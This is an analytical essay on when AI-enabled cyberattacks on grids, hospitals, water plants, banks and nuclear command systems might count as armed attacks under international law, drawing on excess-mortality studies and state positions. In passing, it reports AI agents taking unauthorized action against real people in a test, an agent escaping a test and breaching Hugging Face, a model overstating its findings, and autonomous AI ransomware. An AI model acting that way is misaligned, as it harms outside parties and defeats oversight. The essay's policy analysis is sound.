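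The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security considers much of the AI-enabled activity currently noisy enough for well-equipped defenders to notice, and thinks established precautions such as stronger logins, prompt patching and protected backups still work. It expects the attacks to become quieter and more selective as the technology improves.

There is less public evidence about recovery. Canada restored its export-permit system in three days, but it is unclear whether AI helped. Repairs can also disrupt services. Canada took some government websites, including the defense department's recruitment site, offline to install security patches. The faster AI finds flaws, the more often defenders will have to choose between leaving a system exposed and temporarily shutting it down.

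That choice is harder at a power station than in an office. The American agencies advise owners to test every controller update before installing it, which takes time. Some owners don't know that their controllers can be reached from the internet, because an outside contractor set up the connection. AI will probably protect office networks sooner than it protects the equipment whose failure could kill people. If so, it could prevent many data thefts but few of the attacks most likely to reach a declared threshold.

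### What brings an attack closer to the threshold

The evidence for AI's effect is strongest on the number of targets an attacker can attack at once. Suppose that each attempt on a water plant has a 1% chance of causing serious harm. A group that makes ten attempts has about a 10% chance of at least one success. With 500 attempts, the chance is above 99%, and five would succeed on average. These figures are invented, and they assume that the attempts are independent and that defenders don't learn from the early ones. But they illustrate how AI could make threshold-level harm more likely without making any single intrusion more destructive.

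The time between access and harm determines whether anyone can intervene. Three hours to administrator-level access is already short for an organization that must hold a meeting before disconnecting a server, and the Canadian Centre advises practicing for incidents that unfold within hours instead of days. To cause physical damage, attackers have usually had to spend longer studying the target from inside, which gives defenders a chance to find them. It isn't known how much AI can shorten that period. If AI eliminated most of it, a victim might not discover the intrusion until the damage had occurred.

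AI could increase or reduce a cyberattack's precision, meaning how closely its effects match what the attacker intended. A state that wants to disrupt its rival without provoking a military reply needs to control how much breaks and for how long. AI could help by working out which systems in a network depend on which others. But a model that overstates its findings, as Claude did in 2025, might report that a switch controls only the lights in an office when it also powers a hospital. An attacker who relied on that report could cross a threshold by mistake.

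A cyberattack can also spread to victims the attacker did not intend to hit. Many organizations share cloud providers and suppliers, and the Canadian Centre warns that an incident at one of these can disrupt essential services well beyond the first victim. Faster attacks leave the attacker less time to notice the spread and stop the attack. AI agents can attack targets that nobody chose. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. A government that used such an agent against a single ministry could unintentionally shut down a neighboring country's hospitals too.

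## Which AI-enabled attacks would meet the criteria

Under nearly every government's declared criteria, using AI would affect whether a cyberattack counts as an armed attack only if it changed the effects, for instance by making a blackout longer, wider or harder to repair. The same regional blackout would cause the same deaths and costs, and would be classified the same way, whether fifty skilled hackers or two people with an AI model caused it.

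The five attacks below are invented. Each takes place between two states at peace, and the victim knows which state is responsible, so only the effects are in doubt. No government has yet classed a real cyber operation as an armed attack. *Article 51 and cyberspace* (Martynova, 2025) attributes this to the low intensity of the operations so far. The estimates of harm therefore come mostly from blackouts that cyberattacks didn't cause, ransomware attacks on hospitals and one contaminated well.

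### A regional blackout lasting several days

Attackers use AI to break into sixty substations at once, switch them off and lock out the operators. Ten million people lose power for five days.

Researchers have estimated the deaths from three power failures in broadly the same way. They predicted how many people would have died on those days anyway and subtracted that from the number who did. For New York City's blackout of August 14 and 15, 2003, Anderson and Bell (2012) fitted a model to deaths from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather and season, and estimated about 90 extra deaths. Deaths from disease rose by 25%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range that fits the data) of 12% to 41%. Accidental deaths rose by 122% (28% to 287%).

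The Texas outages of February 2021 left about 12 million people without power over five days, according to *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand*. The Texas Tribune (2022) reported that the state's final count was 246 deaths between February 11 and June 4, including people who died later of injuries from the storm. Using the subtraction method, BuzzFeed arrived at a best estimate of 702 deaths in the worst week alone, with a range of 426 to 978, the Austin radio station KUT (2021) reported.

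Both Texas figures combine the effects of the blackout and the cold. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* partly separates these effects by comparing Texas nursing homes that lost power or water in the storm with those that lost neither. The mortality rate was 0.13% higher in the homes that lost service (interval 0.03% to 0.23%). Losing power or water therefore seems to have killed some people who would have survived the cold alone.

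Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours on a mild day in April 2025. According to *Blackout in Spain*, the Spanish grid operator ruled out a cyberattack the next day. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over three days, with an interval of 28 to 300. Officials had confirmed seven. It found no clear increase in Portugal. Over the whole week, the estimate for Spain fell to 72, with an interval that includes zero, perhaps because some very frail people died only a few days earlier than they would have anyway.

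Scaled to a region of ten million people, these estimates come to about 35 deaths for Spain, 110 for New York and, using BuzzFeed's figure, 240 for Texas. The comparison is crude because the outages differed in length and weather, but it suggests a five-day blackout could easily kill as many people as the flood in the dam example, which drowned 40.

The costs would also be large. Forecasts put the damage from the Texas storm above $100 billion, though that figure includes burst pipes and other harm from the cold. The 2003 blackout, which affected much of the northeastern United States and Ontario, cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion, according to estimates reported by the joint American and Canadian inquiry.

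A cyberattack that caused a five-day blackout in winter would probably meet Germany's criteria, because Germany counts indirect deaths. It would probably also meet those of Singapore, Italy and Norway, which include severe disruption of infrastructure. France could count the blackout as national paralysis or economic damage, although the return of power would weigh against that. The attack could meet Finland's and Switzerland's criteria only if they accepted the deaths as effects of the attack.

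If the attack also destroyed equipment, those two governments would disagree less. According to *The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026), the largest transformers take 18 months to three years to replace. Weather and duration could also affect whether an attack qualifies. A ten-hour power failure in mild weather, like Spain's, would probably not meet any state's threshold, even if it killed more than a hundred people, because in the first days a government would know of only a few of the deaths.

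### Many hospitals at once

Attackers use AI to wipe or encrypt the computers of sixty hospitals in one region on the same night. Doctors lose patient records, scans and laboratory results, and emergency departments send ambulances elsewhere.

*Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), the main study of how ransomware attacks on hospitals affect patients, matched 74 attacks on 163 American hospitals with records from Medicare, the public insurance program that mostly covers people over 65. Among patients already in the hospital when an attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34 to 38%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

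An earlier version of the study, *Hacked to Pieces* by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, shows how uncertain the death figures are. It compared the death rate of patients who were in the hospital when the attack began with that of patients discharged in the five weeks before, then subtracted the same difference at hospitals that had not been attacked. The estimated rise in the death rate was 0.77 or 1.2 percentage points, depending on which hospitals served as the comparison. The smaller estimate falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The paper also found no rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the patients may have been so ill that they would have died within weeks anyway, or the measure may be too noisy to reveal an increase.

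If each of the sixty hospitals had 200 patients, those rates would mean roughly 90 to 145 extra deaths. That estimate could be too high because the rates are for Medicare patients, who are older than most. It could also be too low because nearby hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients whom the attacked hospitals turned away, and McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths at the nearby ones. An attack on every hospital in a region would remove that alternative. Diverting patients is already harder in rural areas. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack* (2024) reports that the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times farther away for rural hospitals than for urban ones.

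The closest real case is WannaCry, ransomware that spread through English hospitals in 2017. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found about 6% fewer admissions at infected hospitals but no significant change in activity across the health service. A later study, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, links WannaCry's impact to higher hospital mortality that year, but this doesn't show that the attack caused the increase, since hospitals with outdated computers may have had other problems too.

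Britain has said that attacks on essential medical services might count as armed attacks, and Germany could take the deaths into account. France might regard a three-week disruption as reversible. Finland and Switzerland would again have to decide whether the deaths were effects of the attack. The attack would meet the criteria much more clearly if the attackers altered drug doses or blood types instead of wiping files, because patients would then die of the treatment. AI could push this scenario over the threshold by letting a small team hit all sixty hospitals before any could warn the others.

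### Whether an indirect death counts

Suppose a woman has a stroke three streets from one of these hospitals. Its scanner isn't working, so the ambulance takes her to another hospital forty minutes away, where she dies. Is her death an effect of the cyberattack?

The patient must at least have been likely to survive without the attack, which is hard to prove in a single case because many people die of strokes in hospitals that work perfectly. The second question is whether the death was foreseeable, which Australia and New Zealand consider in judging uses of force. Hospitals often send ambulances elsewhere when their systems fail, and McGlave and colleagues found that attacked hospitals treated 26% fewer patients arriving by ambulance. Anyone who disables an emergency department can therefore expect some patients to arrive late at the next one. The death would be much harder to foresee if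 the attackers had wiped a payroll company's files and the hospital's scanner was idle because its unpaid operator had stayed home.

In *Reinterpreting the Legality of Forcible Self-Defence in Response to Non-Kinetic Cyber Attacks* (2024), the Australian lawyer Ben Hines classifies a cyberattack as physical only if it causes physical harm directly. If code makes a machine spin until it breaks, he treats the breakage as a physical effect of the attack, but if a power cut stops surgeons from operating, he treats the harm to the patient as indirect and the attack as non-physical. He would still count such an attack as an armed attack if it were grave enough. But a government that adopted his distinction and also required physical harm would exclude almost all the deaths in the blackout and hospital scenarios.

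That would be an odd result under a test that compares cyberattacks with conventional weapons. If a missile cut the power to a hospital and patients on ventilators died, few governments would exclude them from the death toll. It makes more sense to treat directness as a matter of degree, as the *Tallinn Manual* does by listing it among several factors. The woman's death would then count, but for less than the death of a patient in surgery when the power failed. A death two years later from a cancer that doctors missed because a scan was canceled would count for very little.

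Excess-death studies estimate how many people died without identifying them, so the victim government could publish a total but be unable to name most of the dead. Even the total may be unclear. Spain's mortality monitoring system, described in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, put the three-day excess at 147 deaths, with an interval from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. Konstantinoudis and Riou's firmer estimate appeared 15 months after the blackout. A government that used force in the first week would be relying on a forecast of indirect deaths, while one that waited for a reliable count would struggle to argue that force was still necessary.

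### Tampering with water treatment

Attackers use AI to reach the controllers at a city's water plant. They switch off the chlorine and make the monitors show normal readings.

Cutting the chlorine might do nothing, since chlorine protects people only from germs that are in the water. But in May 2000, in the small town of Walkerton, Ontario, heavy rain washed bacteria from cattle manure into a town well that had too little chlorine. Seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill. A public inquiry found that continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors would have prevented the outbreak, which is why attackers would want to falsify the readings.

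Attackers could instead release too much of a treatment chemical. That could hurt people faster, but residents might notice the taste or smell, and the chemical would become diluted as it spread through the pipes. Staff who test samples by hand could catch either attack.

Any deaths would follow directly from the attack, because the water is meant for drinking. If dozens of people died, nearly every government that has published criteria could call it an armed attack, including Finland and Switzerland. Seven deaths might meet Estonia's wording, but other governments could find the scale too small. If staff noticed in time and told residents to boil their water, the attack would not meet any government's criteria, even if it was meant to kill. AI would matter most if it helped the attackers understand the plant well enough to get past its alarms and deceive its staff.

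### Destroying financial records

An AI agent spends two months secretly corrupting the backups of account records at a country's largest banks. Attackers then delete the original records, and when the banks restore them from the backups, the balances are wrong.

Bahrami and colleagues describe this use of AI and argue that it makes the loss effectively permanent. They cite the attack on Iran's Bank Sepah in June 2025, which reportedly erased data, closed branches and shut down cash machines. That attack came four days after Israel began bombing Iran, so it does not show how a state at peace would classify such a loss. Banks can also rebuild their records from customers' statements, other banks' records of payments between them, and offline backups, which an agent cannot reach. Rebuilding millions of accounts could still take weeks, during which people might not be able to pay rent or buy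 food.

France's criteria could cover this attack if the economic damage were considerable. Finland has left the question open. Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway might call it only an illegal use of force. Most other governments have not said. The attack would come closer to the threshold if it stopped the whole payment system instead of a few banks, or if the records could not be recovered. It would come closer still if people died because pharmacies and food suppliers could no longer trade.

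### The case for counting attacks without physical damage

Hines argues that the law already lets a state use force in self-defense against some attacks that damage nothing physical. The argument starts from Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which bans "force", while nearly all the other articles that mention force use the term "armed force". In its cases on the use of force, the International Court of Justice has ruled only on physical attacks, but it has never said that the effects must be physical. Some acts in the UN's definition of aggression, such as a blockade of ports, also need not damage anything.

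Hines proposes a test based on what a state needs to function, rather than on physical damage. A cyberattack would be an armed attack if the victim had clear and convincing evidence that a hostile act had "fundamentally compromised" infrastructure crucial to its ability to function as a state, or was about to do so. A complete shutdown of the power grid would qualify, but reduced output would not. The test would also cover attacks on the central banking system, but not those on a single stock exchange or the public transport network.

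Hines acknowledges that few scholars take this view. Martynova follows the *Tallinn Manual* in associating armed attacks with death, serious injury or significant destruction, and warns that classifying cyber operations as armed attacks could escalate conflicts by justifying military responses. Hines's evidence from governments also supports the view less than Hines suggests. Hines quotes a Dutch statement that a cyber operation with very serious economic effects may be a "use of force", but adds the words "or an armed attack". Hines also cites former NATO secretary general Jens Stoltenberg, who mentioned WannaCry when he said that a serious cyberattack could trigger Article 5, but the allies did not invoke the article over WannaCry. Hines cites a 2011 Pentagon report as evidence that the United States would treat major economic attacks as armed attacks, but Schmitt and Pakkam list only France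 as having clearly said so.

The proposed test sets no minimum duration, so a nationwide grid shutdown that engineers reversed in two hours might pass it. The test by Gill and Tibori-Szabó avoids this problem by requiring disruption to be prolonged and hard to reverse.

Hines argues persuasively that the Charter's text does not require physical damage, but governments have not agreed to count attacks without it. A government that counts indirect deaths would need Hines's argument mainly for the bank records scenario.

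### Mass espionage

In a hypothetical case, attackers use AI to break into 3,000 ministries, companies and laboratories, copy everything they find, and sort it in a week. Without AI, the same work might take hundreds of analysts several years.

AI would probably increase the size of espionage operations more than that of other cyber operations, but copying data meets none of the declared criteria, however many files or victims are involved. Hines would also exclude espionage, because nearly all states spy and treating it as grounds for force could lead to widespread escalation.

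The theft could lead to deaths if, for example, the files named informants whom a hostile intelligence service then tracked down and killed. Those deaths would be foreseeable, but they would depend on a separate decision to kill, and the victim state would have a much stronger complaint about the killings than about the theft. The operation itself could meet the criteria if the intruders used their access to take control of systems and cause harm. In extreme cases, such as an intruder gaining the ability to direct a state's nuclear weapons, Hines would count the loss of control itself as enough.

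### Whether AI makes cyberattacks equal to physical weapons

Bahrami and four colleagues argue that AI is making cyberattacks comparable to physical weapons. Four of the five work at companies that research or sell AI security. The group says a strategic weapon has to be ready when leaders want it, do damage on a national scale, and work repeatedly. Cyberattacks have rarely met all three conditions. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer has argued that hackers who gain one of speed, intensity or control usually lose some of the other two. Bahrami and colleagues think this trade-off reflects the limits of human teams, and that AI can reduce it by managing many break-ins at once and replacing those that defenders shut down.

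The central idea is that damage accumulates when an attacker causes new faults faster than crews can repair old ones. If AI agents disable 12 substations a day and crews restore 8, for example, 40 are out of service after ten days. A grid that stays down for weeks is as useless to the people who depend on it as one destroyed by bombs.

That arithmetic assumes the agents never lose access. If the operators cut the substations off from outside networks after two days, no new faults occur, and crews can clear the remaining 8 in one more day. Bahrami and colleagues concede that AI also helps defenders, but they think attackers currently have the advantage because they need only one way in while defenders must guard them all. This argument explains break-ins well but fits a long blackout less well, because the attacker must keep succeeding at many sites, and each new fault gives defenders another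 chance to find out how it was done.

The evidence does not yet support their broader claim. They acknowledge that open sources contain no complete example of a strategic cyber campaign that relied on AI. Their strongest case is a series of six operations against Iran that they attribute to Israel. They describe Israel's use of AI in intelligence and targeting but give no evidence that AI carried out any of the six intrusions. They also cite a 2007 American test in which a cyberattack wrecked a 27-ton generator, which shows that code could break heavy machinery long before today's AI.

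If AI makes cyberattacks more damaging, governments would not need new criteria. A blackout that AI extended from two days to three weeks would be more likely to count as an armed attack because more people would die and more of the economy would stop. Conversely, if AI helped engineers restore power in one day instead of five, an attack that would otherwise have crossed the threshold might not.

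The table gives the most likely classification of each scenario under the declared criteria. The classifications are judgments, since no government has ruled on cases like these.

| Scenario | Likely effects | Criteria it could meet | Where it would probably fall short | What would tip it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-day blackout affecting ten million people | Dozens to hundreds of indirect deaths; billions of dollars in losses | Germany, Singapore, Italy, Norway; France if much of the country stops | Finland and Switzerland, unless they accept indirect deaths | Extreme weather, a longer outage, destroyed transformers |
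| Sixty hospitals disabled at once | Possibly around 100 indirect deaths, with wide uncertainty; weeks of disruption | Germany; possibly the United Kingdom | France if services recover quickly; Finland and Switzerland, unless they accept indirect deaths | No working hospital nearby, altered doses or blood types |
| Tampering with water treatment | Nothing if staff notice; otherwise illness and possibly deaths | Nearly all, if dozens die | All, if staff catch it in time | False readings that hide the danger until people drink the water |
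| Destruction of financial records | Large losses; few or no deaths at first | France | Most others, though Finland leaves the question open | Failure of the whole payment system, unrecoverable records, shortages of food or medicine |
| Mass espionage | Stolen secrets | None | All | Use of the access to take control of systems and cause harm |

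## Whether many small attacks can be counted as one

Each attack in the scenarios above is large and happens once. Hackers more often carry out long series of small attacks, and a government that judged each one separately might never conclude that an armed attack had occurred, however much harm the series did. Accumulation of effects is the doctrine of treating such a series as one armed attack because of its combined harm. Lawyers also call it "accumulation of events" or *Nadelstichtaktik*, German for "needle-prick tactics".

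### Where the doctrine comes from

The doctrine is older than cyberattacks. In the 1970s Israel bombed Palestine Liberation Organization strongholds in Lebanon and said it was responding to a series of small attacks. According to Opinio Juris' *Deterring the Next Invasion* (2023), Israel's theory was that the attacks together could justify self-defense even if none could alone. The legal researcher Angela Morello writes in *Low-Intensity Cyber Operations and Regulation of the Resort to Force* (Lieber Institute, 2024) that Portugal also relied on this reasoning before 1986 and that Zambia was willing to. All three states said they had tolerated small attacks for a long time first.

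The International Court of Justice has considered adding attacks together in three cases, which Just Security's *Aggregating Illegality* reviews. In the Nicaragua case, the Court asked whether cross-border raids amounted "singly or collectively" to an armed attack. In its 2003 judgment on American strikes on Iranian oil platforms, it considered whether an attack on shipping qualified as one, alone or combined with others. Two years later, it remarked that Uganda's military advance into Congo was not a necessary or proportionate response to a series of cross-border attacks.

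Just Security reads these passages as implicitly endorsing the view that small attacks can be counted together. That seems fair, since the Court would have had little reason to ask the question if the answer could never matter. But the claim of self-defense failed in all three cases, and the Court has never upheld a use of force on the ground that small attacks added up to an armed attack.

Just Security also cites Article 15 of the general rules on state responsibility, under which a state can break an obligation through a series of acts "defined in aggregate as wrongful". The drafters' examples were wrongs that are systematic by nature, such as genocide and apartheid, but tribunals have applied the article more widely, for instance to governments that take over an investor's property bit by bit. Even on the wider reading, how grave a series must be still depends on Article 51 of the UN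 Charter, not on Article 15.

### What has to connect the attacks

The *Tallinn Manual*, as quoted by Schmitt and Pakkam, sets three conditions for counting several incidents as one armed attack. The same attacker, or several acting in concert, must have carried out the incidents, the incidents must be related, and together they must have the scale and effects of an armed attack. The manual calls for "convincing evidence" that all three conditions are met.

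France said in its 2019 statement, included in CCDCOE's collection, that cyberattacks that are not armed attacks individually can together count as one if "the accumulation of their effects reaches a sufficient threshold of gravity". The cyberattacks must be coordinated and come from one entity or from several acting in concert. Singapore also requires a common attacker or attackers acting in concert, but it doesn't separately require coordination. It would count cyberattacks together with physical ones. Belgium looks for links between the attacks "in time, source, and cause".

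Small attacks can be counted together only if they cause a kind of harm that counts under the criteria states have declared. Twenty power cuts that each kill one person might therefore amount to an armed attack, because a government can add up the deaths, but no number of file thefts would.

Adding attacks together is harder to justify when they are disruptions that hurt nobody. Morello points out that states used to add up border raids and skirmishes, each already a minor use of force. In cyberspace they may be adding up operations that would not individually be force at all, such as taking a payment website offline for an afternoon. That extends the doctrine much further, and the Court's three cases, which all concerned physical violence, give little support for it.

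### NATO's wording and the silence of most states

At their Brussels summit in June 2021, NATO allies recognized that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might in certain circumstances amount to an armed attack. The alliance's press office told Defense One (*When Does a ‘Cyber Attack’ Demand Retaliation?*, 2021) that the word "cumulative" was deliberate, and that several low-impact incidents by the same attacker could do as much harm as one destructive cyberattack. It denied that this lowered the threshold for Article 5, saying NATO had never defined one and would decide case by case.

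That denial is hard to accept, because if a series of attacks can now qualify when no single attack in it could, more situations can lead to Article 5 than before, even if no one can say exactly where the line was. NATO's wording has also become firmer. The 2023 version, which Schmitt and Pakkam quote, dropped both "significant" and "in certain circumstances".

NATO has not yet applied the doctrine. An official repeated the 2021 wording during Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when governments feared that cyberattacks would spread to other countries, according to The Express Tribune's *Cyberattack on NATO could trigger collective defence clause*. In July 2026, NATO condemned Russia's "ongoing cyber campaigns against Allies and Ukraine" (NATO, 2026). The doctrine is meant for such campaigns, but NATO did not mention Article 5 or an armed attack in its statement.

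Governments that have taken a position generally accept that many small attacks can be counted as one, as Austria, Belgium, France and Singapore do in their national positions. Defense One adds Britain, but quotes it as saying only that a pattern of cyber activity might together be "an internationally wrongful act justifying a response". That response could be a countermeasure without any force. Canada likewise adds up cyber activities to decide whether they have violated its sovereignty, but such a violation would not by itself permit force.

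Most states have not said whether many small attacks can be counted as one. The passages on self-defense that CCDCOE quotes from Germany, Finland, Poland, Ireland and Switzerland don't mention accumulation. Germany, Finland and Poland have accepted NATO's language on it as members, but Ireland and Switzerland don't belong to NATO. No government in CCDCOE's collection openly rejects the doctrine. Brazil comes closest, because it wants states to read the right of self-defense narrowly.

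The United States needs the doctrine less because it does not distinguish a use of force from an armed attack. It would still need a way to add up operations that are each too minor to be a use of force.

### Why AI makes a series the likelier route

Hackers usually have to damage a physical process or stop a vital service for a long time to cross a threshold with one attack. They can also cross it with a series of easier attacks, and AI helps most with repetition.

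Each extra attack may soon cost almost nothing. In July 2026, according to Just Security, researchers reported what they called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack. An AI agent broke into a server, looked for passwords, moved through the network, encrypted the data and wrote the ransom demand. When a login step failed, the agent corrected itself within 31 seconds. Geoff McDonald, a security researcher at Microsoft, sees "little stopping threat actors" from running thousands or tens of thousands of campaigns at once.

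If hackers disabled the sixty hospitals in the earlier example one a week instead of all on one night, the estimated toll would still be roughly 90 to 145 deaths, assuming the same harm at each hospital. The toll could be lower, because neighboring hospitals could take in more of the patients. Each attack would kill about two people, most of them already very ill, and officials might treat it as another ransomware case.

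### A thousand intrusions

Suppose an attacker uses AI to break into the controls of 1,000 small utilities. In this invented example, each intrusion has a 2% chance of causing an outage, and half the outages kill one person while the rest kill nobody. The expected number of outages is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, and the expected number of deaths is 20 × 0.5 = 10.

If the intrusions are independent, the toll will average 10 and fall between 4 and 17 about 98% of the time. Suppose instead that all 1,000 utilities share one flaw, so that there is a 2% chance that every intrusion causes an outage, and otherwise none does. The expected toll is still 10 (2% of 500), but the attacker will usually kill nobody and occasionally kill about 500 people.

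Real campaigns would probably fall in between. The middle column of the table assumes ten different flaws, each shared by 100 utilities. The last row uses 40 deaths, the toll of the invented dam attack, as an example of harm that would very probably count as an armed attack.

| | 1,000 separate risks | Ten flaws, each shared by 100 utilities | One flaw shared by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 10 | 10 | 10 |
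| Chance that nobody dies | Almost none | 82% | 98% |
| Deaths if a shared flaw causes outages | — | About 50 for each flaw | About 500 |
| Chance of at least 40 deaths | Less than one in a billion | 18% | 2% |

Governments judge attacks mainly by their actual effects, so two campaigns that look the same on paper can have opposite legal results. If each intrusion's risk is independent of the others, the victim suffers about twenty outages and ten deaths, spread out over time. No single outage would be an armed attack, and the series could qualify only if the outages were counted together. Even then, ten deaths might satisfy Estonia's wording but seem too few to other governments. The 980 intrusions that caused no outage would add nothing to the toll.

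The doctrine of accumulation hardly matters when the attacks all depend on one shared flaw. Either the flaw causes no outages and there is no harm to add up, or it causes a thousand at once and nearly every government could treat the result as a single armed attack. The doctrine therefore helps a victim more with steady, limited losses than with a rare disaster.

An attacker could easily misjudge this risk. If it ran the shared-flaw campaign 35 times, it would have about a 51% chance of causing the disaster at least once. But the first twenty campaigns might well cause no outages, and both governments could come to see them as routine. A later campaign might then kill 500 people, even though the attacker had done the same thing many times before without drawing a military response.

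AI could move campaigns toward either end of the table. A tool that uses the same technique everywhere would make many targets fail together, while an agent that adapts to each site would make their failures more independent. The ten-flaw case suggests that a campaign can be most likely to cross a threshold when its targets share some flaws but not all, because each failure is big enough to matter and there are ten chances for one to happen.

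### Force over routine hostility

The legal scholar Christian Tams warned that counting small attacks together could become an "open-ended license to use force". States constantly suffer hostile cyber operations. Ransomware gangs alone claimed 6,883 attacks in 2025, 19% more than the year before, according to a study that Just Security cites. If there were no time limit, a government could count 40 deaths against an adversary whose operations had killed two people a year for twenty years, even though nothing had changed between the two countries.

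The United States has cited a series of attacks to justify using force, even though the attacks did little damage. In October and November 2023, it bombed facilities in Syria used by Iran's Revolutionary Guards and groups linked to them, and described the strikes as self-defense against "a series of attacks" on its personnel. Morello notes that the Pentagon had called those attacks unsuccessful. They were physical attacks by militias, and under its own view of the law the United States did not need to count them together to justify force. It still stressed their frequency more than the harm they did.

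Supporters reply that refusing to add attacks together would reward anyone who divided a large attack into small ones. If killing 100 people in a night is an armed attack, it seems odd for the victim to lose its right of self-defense because the attacker spread the same killings over fifty nights. This is a good argument for adding up the attacks in a planned campaign but a poor one for adding up twenty years of unrelated incidents, which is why Belgium's requirement of a link in time matters. Defense One asked in 2021 whether the activities must occur together or within a limited period, and NATO's wording still leaves this unclear.

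Necessity and proportionality also limit any response. Necessity can be easier to show for a series of attacks than for a single attack that is over, because the government may expect another one soon. But Morello observes that answering minor, temporary disruptions with force would tend to look unnecessary or disproportionate from the start. If every intrusion exploits the same flaw, the victim may be able to end the campaign by repairing it. Repairing a thousand different flaws is much harder, so force could be easier to justify as necessary against the campaign that kills about ten people than against the one that might kill 500.

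States could also count small attacks together without claiming a right to use force. A series that amounted to a violation of sovereignty would justify countermeasures. This would let states respond to most campaigns of small attacks, and Tams's warning would not apply.

### Tying the incidents together

To count incidents together, the victim must also show that one attacker, or several working together, caused them. This is harder than tracing a single attack, and attackers have a reason to make it harder. The legal scholar Marco Roscini, quoted in Just Security, notes that an attacker will often not want the victim to realize that the attacks belong to a coordinated strategy.

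AI can make it harder to tell whether attacks belong to the same campaign. Agents working for one attacker may each behave differently, which makes their attacks look unrelated. Unconnected hackers may also use the same tool, which makes their attacks look like one campaign. Many people have copies of Artex, for example, so finding it in two attacks is weak evidence that the same attacker carried out both.

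In Lieber Institute's *The “Aggregated” Accumulation of Events Doctrine* (2026), Paul Ducheine, an army lawyer at NATO's Defense College, proposes loosening the requirement. In his invented case, set in December 2031, a corrupted phone update disables mobile payments and sets off riots, ransomware stops trains across Europe and leads to a fatal collision, and sabotage contributes to power cuts in Sweden and Denmark. The evidence points to Belarusian internet addresses, a Chechen hacking group with ties to Russian intelligence, and three saboteurs with Russian and Belarusian diplomatic papers. NATO's council declares that all of this, including harm to different allies and acts by different attackers, amounts to one armed attack.

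Ducheine compares the attackers to a multinational army. If the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had invaded West Germany, NATO would not have treated each country's troops separately. But soldiers who cross a border under one command are clearly acting together, while the suspects in this case might share only an enemy. Ducheine accepts that the attackers need a sufficient connection, such as a common goal or a coordinated campaign under some kind of unified command, and that proving one may be hard and slow. In the invented case, however, the council decides within five days, and its decision would be the first of its kind.

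A government needs to connect only enough harmful incidents to reach the threshold. In the example with separate risks, it would look mainly at about twenty outages rather than all 1,000 intrusions. AI can also help defenders with this work. After an OpenAI agent escaped from a test in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used another AI model to reconstruct the agent's roughly 17,600 actions, according to Just Security.

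Reconstructing what happened inside one company is still easier than linking outages at twenty utilities, perhaps in several countries. If investigators could connect only six of the ten deaths to the same attacker, the government could count only those six.

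## Interference with nuclear command and warning systems

A single cyberattack on the systems that control a country's nuclear weapons could be extremely grave even if it broke nothing and hurt nobody. These systems warn of an attack, using satellites that sense the heat of rocket engines and radars that follow missiles in flight. Secure links let leaders confer and decide on a response, and other links carry their orders to submarines, bombers and missile silos. Nautilus Institute's *Counter Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* describes the American version as a network meant to survive an attack and keep the president in contact with all nuclear-capable forces.

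Deterrence depends on command and warning systems as well as on weapons. A country that can't see an attack coming, or can't get an order out, may be unable to retaliate, and a rival who knows this has less reason to hold back. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) points out that weak command systems undermine an assumption strategists often make, that a state can easily keep the ability to retaliate.

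Most of the declared criteria for an armed attack fit interference with nuclear warning systems badly, because they compare a cyberattack's harm with a bomb's, and such interference may cause no immediate harm. For example, hackers might blind a country's warning satellites for twenty minutes without killing anyone, and service would then return. But a missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, so if one had been on its way, the government would have lost most of its time to decide how to respond. It would therefore judge the interference by the attack it could have concealed. The United States and Russia have dealt with this problem mainly in their nuclear doctrines.

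### Threats in American and Russian nuclear doctrine

The US Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* said that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances". These could include non-nuclear attacks on nuclear forces, "their command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities", as quoted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The clause is not limited to particular weapons, so it covers cyberattacks as well as missile strikes.

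James Acton (2018), co-director of the nuclear policy program at the Carnegie Endowment, knew of no earlier American threat of this kind. He called a nuclear response to such an attack "utterly disproportionate" and doubted that anyone would believe the threat.

The Biden administration's 2022 review did not repeat the clause. It called deterring nuclear attack the "fundamental purpose" of American nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, but it also kept them to deter a narrow range of other attacks with strategic effects. Sabotage of the command system could fall within that range. Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon had chosen that year to conduct a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead of a new posture review. The 2022 review is therefore the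 latest formal one, though it may not describe the current administration's thinking.

Under Russia's 2020 doctrine, as the state news agency TASS reported it, Russia could use nuclear weapons in response to enemy action against critical state or military sites whose failure would disrupt nuclear retaliation. The November 2024 revision, translated by the Russia Maritime Studies Institute (2024), keeps this condition while loosening others. The Russian clause can cover civilian sites, such as a power station that supplies a command post, but unlike the American clause of 2018, it does so only if their loss would hamper retaliation.

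China has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so its declared policy rules out a nuclear response to a cyberattack, but not a conventional response. The American and Russian policy documents allow a nuclear response but do not require one, so either government could respond with sanctions or a conventional strike instead.

### How spying could look like the start of an attack

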